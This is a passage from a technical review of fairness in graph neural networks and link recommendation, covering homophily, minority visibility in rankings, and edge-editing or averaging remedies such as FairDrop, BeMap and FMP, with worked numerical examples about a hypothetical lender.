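The contrast doesn't follow from the theorem either. With ten contacts, someone with a local ratio of 0.2 in a graph with an overall ratio of 0.8 should have a gap 0.71 times the typical size, in the opposite direction. For someone with a local ratio of 0.8 in a graph with an overall ratio of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, also reversed, so the heterophilous graph should have the larger increase. This mismatch doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that label and group coincide in training, but because they don't coincide in these datasets, the experiments can't confirm it either.

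The rewiring may also have changed gender homophily, along with label homophily. On Pokec-Fair, the MLP's very large parity gap implies that its job predictions are closely related to gender. If jobs and gender are also closely related in the data, connecting more people with the same kind of job will connect more people of the same gender. The change in fairness could then come from either kind of homophily.

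### Distance from the training examples

A small group can fare worse because few training examples resemble its members, even if its neighbourhoods are not unusual. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, prove an upper limit on a GNN's error rate for any subgroup of nodes. The limit rises with the subgroup's distance from the training set. This distance is the largest difference between any member and its most similar training node, measured after averaging node features over neighbours.

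Suppose the averaged savings of the training examples are 4.5 and 5 months, and a subgroup has three members with 4.4, 3.8 and 2.9 months. They differ from the nearest example by 0.1, 0.7 and 1.6 months, and the subgroup's distance is the largest of these, 1.6. The theorem assumes that people with similar averaged features have similar chances of each outcome. It also assumes that each training node represents an equal number of the subgroup's members, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a minority with few training examples. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a distant subgroup does not necessarily have more errors.

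Ma and colleagues trained four GNNs on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with 20 training nodes per class, and sorted 1,000 test nodes into five equal groups by their distance from the training nodes. Over 40 trials, accuracy fell with distance for every model on every dataset, except for one model on Cora. Accuracy also fell as the number of steps along the graph to the nearest training node increased. Sorting by degree or other measures of centrality produced no consistent pattern. A person with few contacts is therefore not necessarily at a disadvantage if the training data includes similar people.

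An MLP's accuracy also fell with distance, even though an MLP ignores the edges. Ma and colleagues suspected this was because connected documents have similar features, so documents far away in the graph usually have unusual features too. When they added random noise to the features, the pattern disappeared for the MLP on Cora and Pubmed and weakened on Citeseer, but it persisted for the GNNs on all three.

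The choice of training nodes can also bias a GNN towards one outcome. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues took most of the training examples for one class from the most central nodes, and most of the examples for the other classes from the least central. The GNNs then wrongly assigned many more nodes to the first class, but the MLP did not show this trend. If most of the repayers in a lender's training data were well connected and most of the defaulters were poorly connected, its GNN could likewise approve too many people.

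Each of these subgroups contains a fifth of the test nodes, so none is a minority by size, and none is defined by a sensitive attribute. The results apply to minorities only if their members tend to be far from the training examples. This could happen in the lender's graph. If the lender knows the repayment records of 40 randomly chosen applicants, about 32 are in A and 8 in B. Nearly 60% of B's members then have no contact in their own group whose record is known, compared with about 9% of A's members.

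*On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (2025) distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. "Sample size bias" means that the training data represents the population in the right proportions but is too small, as with the lender's eight records from B. "Underrepresentation bias" means that the proportions are wrong, as they would be if only two of the 40 records came from B. Collecting more records in the same way would help with the first problem, but in the second it would leave B's share just as low.

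### Small groups and overlapping groups

Espín-Noboa, Karimi and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining classification performance and bias via network structure and sampling technique*, varied the size of the minority when studying collective classification, an older method that infers people's missing attributes from those of their contacts. Homophilous networks became more prone to bias and low accuracy as the groups became more unequal in size. Their average AUC was about 0.85 with equal groups but 0.67 when the minority was 10% of the population. Heterophilous networks needed only small training samples for accurate and unbiased results.

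Minority subgroups can fare worse partly because the method has to estimate how often members of each group connect to their own group, and a small sample contains very few edges within the minority. With 40 known applicants, the lender would see about 34 edges within A, four between the groups and two within B. One more edge within B would raise the estimate of its within-group share from 0.50 to 0.60, and one fewer would lower it to 0.33. In a strongly heterophilous network, most edges run between the groups, so even a small sample is enough to show the main pattern.

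These experiments come closest to the common claim about homophily and minorities, but they differ from the lender's problem because the method predicts the same attribute that defines the groups. Label homophily and sensitive homophily are therefore the same thing here. The results show that a small group can be hard to identify, not that a model would wrongly refuse its members loans.

Much less is known about people who belong to two minorities at once. The theory and experiments on GNNs in this section mostly use one sensitive attribute with two values. *FairProp* (2026) defines fairness for any number of subgroups, which could include combinations such as women under 25, but how such subgroups fare cannot be determined from a definition alone.

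Separate checks for each attribute can miss a problem entirely. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four subgroups and approves them at these rates:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 40% |
| Men | 40% | 80% |

The approval rate is 60% for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants, so the parity gap is zero for both gender and age. Yet half of the applicants belong to subgroups with a 40% approval rate, while the rate for the other half is 80%.

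Dilution and a lack of examples are likely to be worse for smaller subgroups. If half of each group in the lender's graph are women and contacts form without regard to gender, a woman in B has five contacts on average, of whom 1.25 are also women in B. About four of the 40 applicants with known records are women in B. The error limit that Ma and colleagues prove also applies to such a subgroup, but they did not test it on one.

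## How does homophily affect link suggestions and the visibility of minorities?

Sensitive homophily affects link prediction more directly than other tasks, because the model both learns from edges and predicts them. In a segregated network, group membership helps predict who knows whom, though it may not help predict other outcomes, such as who repays a loan.

Suppose the 200 people in the lender's graph are also the members of a small social network that suggests new contacts. Edges are much more common among some pairs of people than among others:

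| Pair | Possible pairs | Edges | Share with an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in A | 12,720 | 850 | 6.7% |
| Both in B | 780 | 50 | 6.4% |
| One in each group | 6,400 | 100 | 1.6% |

A model that used only people's groups would give two people from the same group about four times the probability of an edge that it gives two people from different groups. If the site suggested only the pairs with the highest probability, every suggestion would join two members of A, although 15% of the existing edges involve someone in B. Real models also use people's features and positions in the graph, so their suggestions are less extreme. But ranking can still turn a moderate difference in probability into a large difference in who appears at the top.

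Suggesting friends of friends has a different effect. The suggestions can be less segregated than the network and still under-represent the minority. Suppose the site picks one of a person's contacts at random, and then one of that contact's contacts. Members of B have half of their contacts in B, while members of A have only 6% of their contacts in B. The chance that someone in B gets a suggestion from B is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.28. Someone in A gets a suggestion from A 92% of the time. If everyone receives the same number of suggestions, 79% of them stay within a group, compared with 90% of the existing edges. (The share would be higher if friends of friends mostly belonged to the same social circle.) Members of B make up only 12% of the people suggested, although they are 20% of the people on the site.

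### Parity between pairs of people

Since a suggestion involves two people, researchers usually compare pairs within groups with pairs between groups:

parity gap for links = | P(suggested, given same group) − P(suggested, given different groups) |

In the table, 6.7% of same-group pairs have an edge, compared with 1.6% of pairs from different groups. A site that suggested pairs at these rates would suggest same-group pairs at a rate 5.1 percentage points higher. To close this gap, 68% of its suggestions would have to be within groups, because 68% of all possible pairs are within groups.

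The equal opportunity gap counts only pairs that have an edge. Researchers hide some edges, train the model on the rest, and check which hidden edges it suggests. Suppose they hide 90 edges within groups and 10 between groups, and the model suggests 60 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. The rates are 67% and 20%, so the gap is 47 percentage points.

The parity gap combines pairs within A and pairs within B, so it doesn't show differences between them. If the site suggested 675 of the 13,500 same-group pairs and 320 of the 6,400 cross-group pairs, both rates would be 5% and the gap would be zero. But all 675 could be pairs within A, and then nobody in B would see another member of B suggested. Researchers who study visibility therefore measure how often members of each group appear in suggestions, or how many of them reach the top of a ranking.

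### Why can a minority disappear from the top ranks?

Some people are more visible than others simply because they have more contacts. To study how this interacts with homophily, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, simulate a network that grows one person at a time. Each newcomer makes a fixed number of contacts, and the probability of choosing person i is

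P(i) = hᵢkᵢ / Σₗ hₗkₗ

where kᵢ is the number of contacts that i already has. The factor hᵢ is h if i belongs to the newcomer's group and 1 − h otherwise, where h is the strength of preference, as in Karimi and Oliveira's networks. At h = 0.5, groups make no difference. At h = 0.8, a newcomer from the minority is as likely to choose a minority member with 10 contacts as a majority member with 40, because 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40.

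Popular people attract more newcomers, which makes them more popular still, so a small disadvantage grows over time. For a minority of 20% in a large network, the equations of Karimi and colleagues imply the following shares:

| Preference h | Minority's share of edge ends | Of the best-connected 10% | Of the best-connected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 57% | 94% |
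| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 14% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When homophily (h) is between 0.5 and 1, the minority has less than its proportional share of the top ranks, and the shortfall is greatest at around 0.8. Four in five newcomers belong to the majority and mostly choose others in the majority, while some of the minority's newcomers also choose popular people in the majority. When h reaches 1, the groups no longer compete for contacts, and the minority regains its proportional share. When h is below 0.5, the majority's newcomers seek out the minority, so the minority dominates the top ranks.

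Karimi and colleagues compared the model with four real networks. In two heterophilous ones, sexual contacts in Brazil and an online dating site, the smaller group's share of the top ranks was larger than its share of the network. In a mildly homophilous co-authorship network of computer scientists, women were 22% of the scientists and held slightly less than 22% of the top ranks. In a strongly homophilous citation network of physics papers, the smaller field's share of the top ranks was far below its share of the papers. Simulations with the same preferences and group sizes mostly reproduced these patterns.

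### When does homophily help a minority?

The table assumes that both groups have the same preference, which hides an important difference. If the majority's preference stays at 0.8, the minority does better the more it prefers its own members:

| Minority's preference | Minority's share of edge ends | Of the best-connected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 22% |

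A minority that mixes freely is almost absent from the top tenth, because its members link to the majority but receive few links in return. A minority with a very strong preference for its own members is slightly overrepresented there relative to its size. The disadvantage in this model therefore comes from the majority's homophily, and the minority's own homophily offsets it.

In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with two algorithms that use the direction of links. PageRank ranks people highly if they receive links from others who rank highly, and Who-to-Follow suggests accounts on a social network. The researchers ran both on simulated networks of 2,000 people, varying each group's preference and the size of the minority. Minorities were mostly under-represented when the majority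 preferred its own members and over-represented when the majority preferred the minority. A minority could overcome under-representation by preferring its own members more strongly than the majority preferred its own. A group that was under-represented in the top 5% of the ranking usually remained so until about the top 80%.

The same paper includes a real network of Wikipedia pages about American politicians. Espín-Noboa and colleagues estimate that pages about men and pages about women both have a mild tendency to link to pages about people of the same gender, with preferences of 0.59 and 0.62. Women are 15% of the politicians, but their pages receive only 11% of the links.

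Homophily can help a minority over time as well. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2022) simulated the long-term effects of several link recommenders. A sufficiently homophilous minority got more than its share of exposure from all of them, while a heterophilous minority got less than its share. How homophilous the minority was affected how fast this disparity grew, and the minority's size affected how large it became. Within each group, the recommenders also made popular people more popular.

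These benefits depend on how people form contacts. In the model of Karimi and colleagues, every newcomer makes the same number of contacts, however selective they are. But at a social gathering, members of a small group who talk mostly to each other have fewer people to meet, and therefore make fewer connections on average. *Stronger together?* (2024) uses the term "homophily trap" for when a minority's structural opportunities get worse as its members interact more with each other.

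Strong homophily also limits access to information. In simulations by Karimi and colleagues, news took much longer to pass between the groups once h reached 0.9, and at h = 1 it never passed between them. A minority with no links to the majority can have its full share of well-connected people and still not hear about a job that only the majority knows of.

### What do suggestion algorithms add?

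Homophily can make a group less visible even when it is the majority. Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau studied Instagram likes and comments from 2014 and 2015, before the site introduced suggested accounts. Women were 54.4% of the users but were under-represented among those with the most connections, according to *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), The Morning Paper's summary of the research. Men preferred men more strongly than women preferred women, even after the researchers controlled for how much people posted.

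Men's preference for men can outweigh a female majority, as an invented example shows. Suppose women make up 54% of a network and give 54% of their likes to women, while men give 60% of theirs to men. Women then receive 0.54 × 54% + 0.46 × 40%, or about 48%, of all likes. Friend-of-friend suggestions based on these likes would point to women about 47% of the time.

The researchers then calculated how often two standard algorithms would suggest each user: the Adamic–Adar index, which scores pairs by the contacts they share, and a two-step random walk, which is much like the friend-of-friend rule. According to Stoica (2020), men already had most of the high positions despite being a minority, and the imbalance was worse when users were ranked by suggestions instead of connections. Women's share also fell more sharply towards the top of the suggestion ranking.

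They also proved a result about a growing network in which some contacts come from suggestions. In the model, people always accept a contact from their own group, but accept one from the other group only with a fixed probability. Without suggestions, the minority's share of connections settles below its share of the population, and with suggestions it settles even lower. This is probably because suggestions lead to well-connected people more often than newcomers' own choices, some of which are completely random. The result supports the claim that suggestions amplify inequality, but it concerns a numerical minority and assumes that both groups are equally reluctant to connect with each other. It therefore doesn't explain the Instagram data, where the larger group was disadvantaged because the groups' preferences differed.

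Other research confirms that the effect depends on the network. *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, by Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues, had already examined the visibility of minorities in people recommenders. *Link recommendations* (2022) follows five algorithms through repeated rounds, in which each round's suggestions change the network and therefore affect the next suggestions. The algorithms could reduce the visibility of minorities, especially when both groups were heterophilous. This seems to conflict with the growth model, in which heterophily makes a minority highly visible.

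The friend-of-friend rule may reconcile the two results. If every edge runs between the groups, a friend of a friend always belongs to one's own group. A minority of 20% has half of all edge ends in such a network, but if everyone receives the same number of suggestions, its members make up only 20% of the people suggested. The suggestions thus take away an advantage the minority had gained from heterophily.

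Whether suggestions increase segregation also depends on which ones people accept. Suppose the lender's graph gains 200 edges from suggestions:

| Suggestion rule | Suggestions within a group | New homophily ratio | New ratio if people accept cross-group suggestions half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely pairs, judged by group | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Same mix as existing edges | 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
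| Friends of friends | 79% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Same rate for all pairs | 68% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The homophily ratio starts at 0.90, so if people accept all suggestions equally often, only the first rule increases it. If they accept cross-group suggestions half as often as same-group ones, a rule that copies the existing mix also increases it.

### How much does adjusted homophily explain?

*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* uses artificial graphs to study the effect of homophily on link prediction under controlled conditions, with 1,024 graphs for each of three settings. The researchers modelled the settings on links between political blogs, friendships on Facebook and co-authorships among scientists. The groups are left-wing and right-wing blogs in the first setting, and women and men in the other two.

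The graphs grow in a similar way to those of Karimi and colleagues, but the preference works differently. A newcomer chooses an existing person with a probability proportional to

number of contacts + (e^β − 1) if both belong to the same group

and to the number of contacts alone if they do not. With β = 3 the bonus is about 19, so a member of the newcomer's group with 10 contacts is as attractive as a member of the other group with 29. In the friendship and co-authorship settings, newcomers first choose one person in this way and then connect to people around that person, as someone does who joins a circle through an acquaintance. The number of new contacts can also vary from person to person. In each setting, the researchers combined 32 values of β with 32 divisions of the population into groups.

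They trained three standard models, including a GCN, to suggest ten contacts to every person, and then measured the statistical parity and equal opportunity gaps. Next, they used regressions to predict each gap from 14 measures of the graph's structure. These included adjusted homophily, differences in the number of contacts, and the average distance between members of different groups. R² is the share of the variation in a gap that a regression explains:

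| Setting | R² for parity | R² for equal opportunity | Share of R² from adjusted homophily alone, parity | The same, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.93 | 93–97% | 89–95% |
| Friendships | 0.99 | 0.97 | 81–89% | 95–97% |
| Co-authorships | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93–0.96 | 83–95% | 97% |

This is the best evidence that segregated graphs produce unequal predictions, at least for edges. Both gaps generally grew with β, and adjusted homophily alone was nearly as good a predictor as all 14 measures together.

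These numbers probably overstate how well one could predict unfairness in real networks. Within each setting, only β and the group sizes vary systematically, and 14 measures of a graph contain a lot of information about those two quantities, whereas real networks differ in many more ways. The artificial graphs also cover a much wider range of homophily than is usual for gender. Adjusted homophily was only 0.06 in the real friendship network and 0.10 in the real co-authorship network, compared with 0.81 for the political blogs. Other differences could matter more among networks that all have values near 0.1.

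To look for such differences, the researchers controlled for adjusted homophily. They ranked the graphs by a structural measure and by a fairness gap, removed from both rankings whatever could be predicted from adjusted homophily, and checked whether the remainders were correlated. They focused on three structural measures: whether one group has more very well-connected people, how mixed individual neighbourhoods are, and how evenly information flows between the groups. Graphs with more structural inequality consistently had larger parity gaps. Equal opportunity gaps correlated positively with structural inequality for some models and settings and negatively for others.

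Structure beyond homophily therefore matters, but group sizes also varied in this test, so the two effects can't be separated. For instance, the mix of groups in people's neighbourhoods depends heavily on the size of each group. Keeping group sizes fixed as well would show whether the other measures have a separate effect.

### Do fairness-aware link predictors cope?

The same paper tests six link predictors designed to be fair, on 256 graphs per setting. Their fairness varied far more from graph to graph than their accuracy did, and none of the six was reliable across all the graph structures. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

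In the political blog setting, three methods reduced the parity gap and improved accuracy. DeBayes corrects for how well connected people are, FLIP trains the model so that its representations reveal less about groups, and MORAL trains a separate model for edges between groups. In the friendship setting, FLIP and CrossWalk were the fairest methods, but each lost some predictive performance. In the co-authorship setting, only DeBayes clearly improved both gaps. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* attributes this to the long distances between women and men in those graphs, and concludes that a method has to address the particular source of the imbalance.

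### Is parity the right measure for links?

*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, a reproducibility study from August 2026, tests the objection that a parity gap hides differences between types of pairs. The alternative is a measure called NDKL. It compares the mix of pairs in a ranking with the mix of edges in the original graph, and gives more weight to the top of the ranking:

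NDKL = Σₖ δₖDₖ / Σₖ δₖ, with δₖ = 1/log₂(k + 1)

Dₖ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mix among the first k suggestions and the mix in the graph. The weight δₖ is 1 for the first position, 0.5 for the third and 0.33 for the seventh.

In the lender's graph, 85% of the edges are within A, 5% are within B and 10% run between the groups. Suppose 90% of the suggestions are within A, none are within B and 10% run between the groups. The share within groups is still 90%, so a measure that combines A and B does not change. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.05. It would be zero if the suggestions had the same mix as the graph.

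In the experiments too, the parity gap hardly changed as suggestions shifted from pairs within one group to pairs within the other, while NDKL changed a lot. The parity gap also changed little with homophily, which is surprising because it closely followed adjusted homophily in the 1,024-graph experiments.

The formula is a likely reason. The study computes the parity gap from only the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs, as the difference between the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs. If 999 of these pairs are within groups and one is across groups, the gap is still close to zero as long as all the scores are similar. This version can therefore miss even the imbalance that the usual definition would reveal. The objection about combining the two groups applies to both versions.

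The reproducibility study acknowledges that a ranking gets a good NDKL score if it preserves the existing mix of edges, however segregated that mix is. For the lender's graph, the best score would come from keeping 90% of suggestions within groups. NDKL can therefore show whether an algorithm adds to segregation, but not whether the original level was fair.

MORAL merges the rankings of its separate models so that the mix of suggestions stays close to the original. It had the lowest NDKL, or tied for the lowest, on all six real graphs in the study, with little apparent loss of accuracy. But on three of those graphs, nearly all of the top 1,000 suggestions from every method that finished were true edges, so the test was too easy to show much about whether fairness reduces accuracy. MORAL did lose accuracy on the harder artificial graphs of the co-authorship setting.

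### Does suggesting likely contacts serve users?

A platform could reasonably reply that it suggests similar people because users want to meet them. *Stronger together?* notes that ties to similar people strengthen a sense of community and belonging, which may be especially valuable to a minority. Requiring equal suggestion rates for all pairs would also mean showing many people contacts they are unlikely to accept.

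The usual accuracy tests only weakly support this reply, because they reward a model for finding edges that already exist, and many of those edges reflect whom people had the chance to meet. If Dana has never met anyone from the other group, no hidden edge can show that she would have liked to. An accurate model may also suggest people she would have found anyway, while a less likely contact could be more useful, particularly if she is looking for work. Columbia News' *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* quotes a researcher on recommendation engines who warns against optimising a single number, such as new friends added, but admits that the alternative is unclear.

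The equal opportunity gap partly avoids this dispute, because closing it requires a platform to find real cross-group contacts as reliably as real within-group contacts, not to suggest unlikely pairs. A model that finds 67% of within-group contacts and 20% of cross-group contacts is failing users who want to connect across groups. But this measure also depends on existing edges, so it can't count the contacts that segregation prevented.

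Most of the evidence on how users respond to suggestions comes from simulations. The Instagram data record real behaviour, but the researchers calculated the suggestions themselves and nobody received them. Karimi and colleagues mention a Twitter study in which white men were over-represented among the most-followed users, though this could have many causes besides suggestions. *Link recommendations* cites more relevant research on deployed systems, in which suggestions on Tumblr and Flickr favoured people who were already popular, but that finding concerns popularity, not group membership. To measure the effect on minorities, a platform could withhold suggestions from a random set of users and compare them with other users over the following months, looking at how many cross-group contacts they make and with whom.

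## Does reducing within-group edges make predictions fairer?

If sensitive homophily causes unequal predictions, weakening its influence should make them more equal. Many remedies based on this idea shrink the gaps, but most also add a training penalty for unequal predictions, which can close a gap whatever its cause. In the few studies that test the two parts separately, the penalty usually shrinks the gap more than the change to the edges does. The best evidence for the claim comes from BeMap, which has no penalty, though it also shrinks the gap in a graph with almost no sensitive homophily to remove.

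### Deleting edges at random

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) deletes edges at random, typically at a higher rate within groups than between them. Each pass through the training data starts from the original graph. FairDrop keeps each between-group edge with probability 1/2 + δ and each within-group edge with probability 1/2 − δ, and the model trains on the remaining graph. The value of δ ranges from 0, which deletes about half of all edges regardless of group, to 0.5, which deletes every within-group edge and no others.

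In the lender's graph of 1,000 edges, the average results would be:

| δ | Edges kept | Sensitive homophily ratio | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 380 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 260 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 180 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The groups in this graph mix at random when δ is about 0.3, and by then three quarters of the edges are gone. Higher values of δ make the graph heterophilous, which can also reveal people's groups, although Spinelli and colleagues describe the highest value as maximum fairness.

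A highly segregated graph needs a much higher setting. At δ = 0.25, the ratio in Pokec-z would fall only from 0.95 to 0.86.

### Balancing each person's neighbours

*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also deletes edges, but it aims for equal numbers from both groups in each person's neighbourhood. Suppose Dana belongs to group A and has eight contacts in A and two in B. Counting Dana, her neighbourhood has nine people from A and two from B. BeMap keeps both contacts from B but only one from A, so the average covers two people from each group.

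In the earlier example with mean savings of five months in A and three in B, both groups would then average (5 + 5 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4 months, whereas averaging over all ten contacts would leave a gap of 1.27 months between the group means. However, Dana's average would now cover only four people, so it would remove less of the noise in her data.

BeMap chooses which contacts to keep by looking at everyone within two steps of each contact. The chance of keeping a contact is proportional to

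1 / (difference between the numbers from the two groups + 1)

A contact connected to 12 people from one group and 9 from the other is therefore five times as likely to stay as one connected to 30 and 11. The mix of groups around each contact matters because a second round of message passing brings in contacts of contacts.

If all of a person's contacts belong to one group, no selection from them can balance the groups. BeMap then keeps a quarter of the contacts, but at least four. Someone with 20 contacts, all in their own group, would keep five. By the formula for two equal groups, this reduces the signal factor from 21 to 6, so averaging still makes the group easier to recognise, but by much less.

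Lin and colleagues tested both methods on node classification. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. The "uniform" version of BeMap gives all of a person's neighbours the same chance of being kept.

| Graph | GCN | FairDrop | BeMap, uniform | BeMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.6 / 8.9 / 7.8 | 67.5 / 9.5 / 7.9 | 69.7 / 5.0 / 2.9 | 68.9 / 1.5 / 1.0 |
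| NBA | 72.2 / 4.0 / 13.1 | 70.8 / 5.4 / 7.3 | 72.7 / 3.7 / 12.0 | 65.4 / 3.5 / 3.8 |
| Bail | 85.9 / 8.5 / 5.8 | 91.8 / 6.8 / 3.3 | 81.8 / 4.4 / 3.3 | 77.7 / 1.8 / 2.7 |
| Credit Defaulter | 75.8 / 17.9 / 15.4 | 68.4 / 14.2 / 12.0 | 75.0 / 14.3 / 11.7 | 72.6 / 10.7 / 8.4 |

FairDrop did not reduce either gap on Pokec-z, the most segregated of the four graphs. Its default settings may have been too weak there. BeMap removed most of both gaps on Pokec-z and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Since BeMap adds no penalty, this is good evidence that segregated neighbourhoods contribute to the gap in Pokec-z.

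It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from balance. The description of the uniform version does not specify whether it still equalises the two groups. If it does not equalise them, about half of the fall in the parity gap on Pokec-z comes from having fewer neighbours.

The Bail result is harder to explain by homophily. That graph has hardly any racial segregation to remove, but BeMap still cut the parity gap from 8.5 to 1.8 points. Accuracy also fell by 8 points, and a drop in accuracy can shrink a parity gap without making the treatment of the groups more equal. An MLP might be the simpler choice here, since Qian and colleagues' MLP was more accurate and had an even smaller gap, although their set-up was different.

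Lin and colleagues used an MLP to check whether averaging reveals people's groups, though they don't report a parity gap for it. They trained an MLP and a GCN on Pokec-z to predict field of work, froze the first layer of each, and trained a simple classifier to guess users' regions from that layer's output. The classifier assigned everyone to the larger region when given the MLP's output. It was much better at recognising users whose neighbours mostly came from the smaller region when given the GCN's output.

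The theory behind BeMap adds less support. It assumes that edges form without regard to group and that averaging leaves each group's mean unchanged. But random edges would bring the two means closer together, and the means would stay unchanged only if everyone's contacts belonged to their own group.

### Editing edges by group and predicted label

Deleting within-group edges can also remove connections that help predict the label. Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues (2026), in *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network*, try to avoid this by raising label homophily while lowering sensitive homophily. They train a GNN to predict everyone's label, then delete every edge between two people in the same group whose predicted labels differ, and train again on the edited graph.

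Suppose 750 of the lender's 1,000 edges join people with the same repayment outcome, and 200 of the remaining 250 join people in the same group. If the predictions are correct, deleting those 200 edges raises the label ratio from 0.75 to 0.94 and lowers the sensitive ratio from 0.90 to 0.88. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues prove that no other type of edge has both effects when deleted. The proof uses true labels, but the procedure has only predicted labels to work with.

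Judging from the published ratios, the edit removed about 23% of the edges in German Credit, and roughly half of these joined people with the same true label. Correct predictions would have raised the label ratio from 0.59 to 0.77, but it rose only to 0.62.

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tested the edit with two fair GNNs. The older one, CAF, represents each person by two lists of numbers, one for the label and one for the group. It penalises differences between the label lists of similar people from different groups. The new method adds two training terms, which pull together people with the same label and push apart the group lists of people from different groups. In the table, the arrows lead from results on the original graph to results on the edited one.

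| Graph | Sensitive ratio | Label ratio | CAF, parity gap | CAF, equal opportunity gap | New method, parity gap | New method, equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 4.5 → 6.8 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 2.9 | 8.8 → 3.4 |
| Bail | 0.53 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 6.4 → 5.5 | 2.1 → 1.8 | 5.1 → 5.6 | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 5.0 → 3.6 | 4.7 → 3.1 | 6.9 → 2.9 | 6.1 → 2.1 |
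| NBA | 0.72 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 8.5 → 5.2 | 4.3 → 8.3 | 5.3 → 5.2 | 8.2 → 4.7 |
| Pokec-n | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 1.6 → 1.5 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 1.5 → 1.3 | 1.9 → 1.7 |

Editing reduced each kind of gap in eight of ten comparisons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two labels, changed by −0.8 to +2.4 points. These results modestly support editing, because many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

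The improvements don't follow the change in sensitive homophily. In the NBA graph, the ratio fell to 0.59, about what random mixing would produce, but the new method's parity gap hardly changed. In German Credit, the same edit lowered the parity gap for one model and raised it for the other. Label homophily also changed in every graph, and both models kept their fairness penalties, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lower sensitive homophily. It also doesn't include an MLP.

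Estimates of the gap that these methods are meant to reduce vary widely. On German Credit, a plain GCN has a parity gap of 3.7 points according to Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, 6.5 according to Lu and colleagues, 35.2 according to Zhu and colleagues, and 36.7 according to Qian and colleagues. The lowest figure may be partly due to Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues choosing among versions of every model, including the GCN, by a score that rewards small gaps. A method can appear to help a lot or very little depending on the baseline gap.

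### Changing how the model averages

Jiang and colleagues leave the edges alone and change the averaging step. Their method, FMP, looks for numbers that keep the following total small:

(λₛ/2) × (differences between neighbours) + ½ × (departure from each person's own features) + λ_f × (parity gap in predicted probabilities)

The first two parts describe ordinary message passing, which makes neighbours more alike while keeping some of each person's own data. The third is a fairness penalty with strength λ_f. In each round, the model averages over neighbours and compares the two groups' mean predicted probabilities. It then pushes the groups' predictions in opposite directions to bring the means together. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023), a later paper on FMP, describes this as aggregation followed by bias mitigation.

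Jiang and colleagues include an MLP in their comparison. The cells again give accuracy, the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap:

| Graph | MLP | GCN | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.5 / 1.6 / 2.2 | 71.8 / 3.3 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 0.8 / 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 72.5 / 1.5 / 3.4 | 73.1 / 3.5 / 5.2 | 72.2 / 0.7 / 1.5 |
| NBA | 65.6 / 22.4 / 18.0 | 61.9 / 23.7 / 17.5 | 73.3 / 18.9 / 13.3 |

FMP has the smallest gaps on all three graphs, although the sensitive ratios are still 0.95, 0.95 and 0.72, so a high ratio need not lead to a large gap. On the two Pokec graphs, FMP is no more accurate than the MLP, so it loses the small gain in accuracy that the GCN gets from the edges. On the NBA graph, the MLP, which doesn't use edges, already has nearly all of the GCN's parity gap, so edges can explain little of it.

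Other researchers have had mixed results with FMP. Lin and colleagues measured a parity gap of 31.4 points with FMP on the NBA graph, compared with 4.0 for a GCN. On Bail, they measured a gap of 22.4 points and an accuracy of only 57% with FMP.

Zhu and colleagues also build a penalty into the averaging. Besides the usual average over neighbours, each person's numbers receive contributions from people throughout the graph, whether or not there is an edge. The weight of person j in the update for person i is

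- k/(N_A × N_B) if the two belong to different groups
- −k/N² if they belong to the same group, which has N members

where k is higher the more similar the two people's current numbers are. The model thus adds signals from the other group and subtracts those from a person's own group. A further weight on the person's own numbers makes all the weights in the extra term sum to zero. To save time, each training pass uses equally large random samples of the two groups.

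The effect is clearest when all pairs are equally similar. The extra term then moves every member of A by the same amount toward B's mean, and every member of B toward A's. This directly corrects the difference between the groups, regardless of which members are connected.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the penalty from which they derived this rule to the output of an ordinary GCN:

| Graph | GCN | GCN with penalty | New averaging rule |
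|---|---|---|---|
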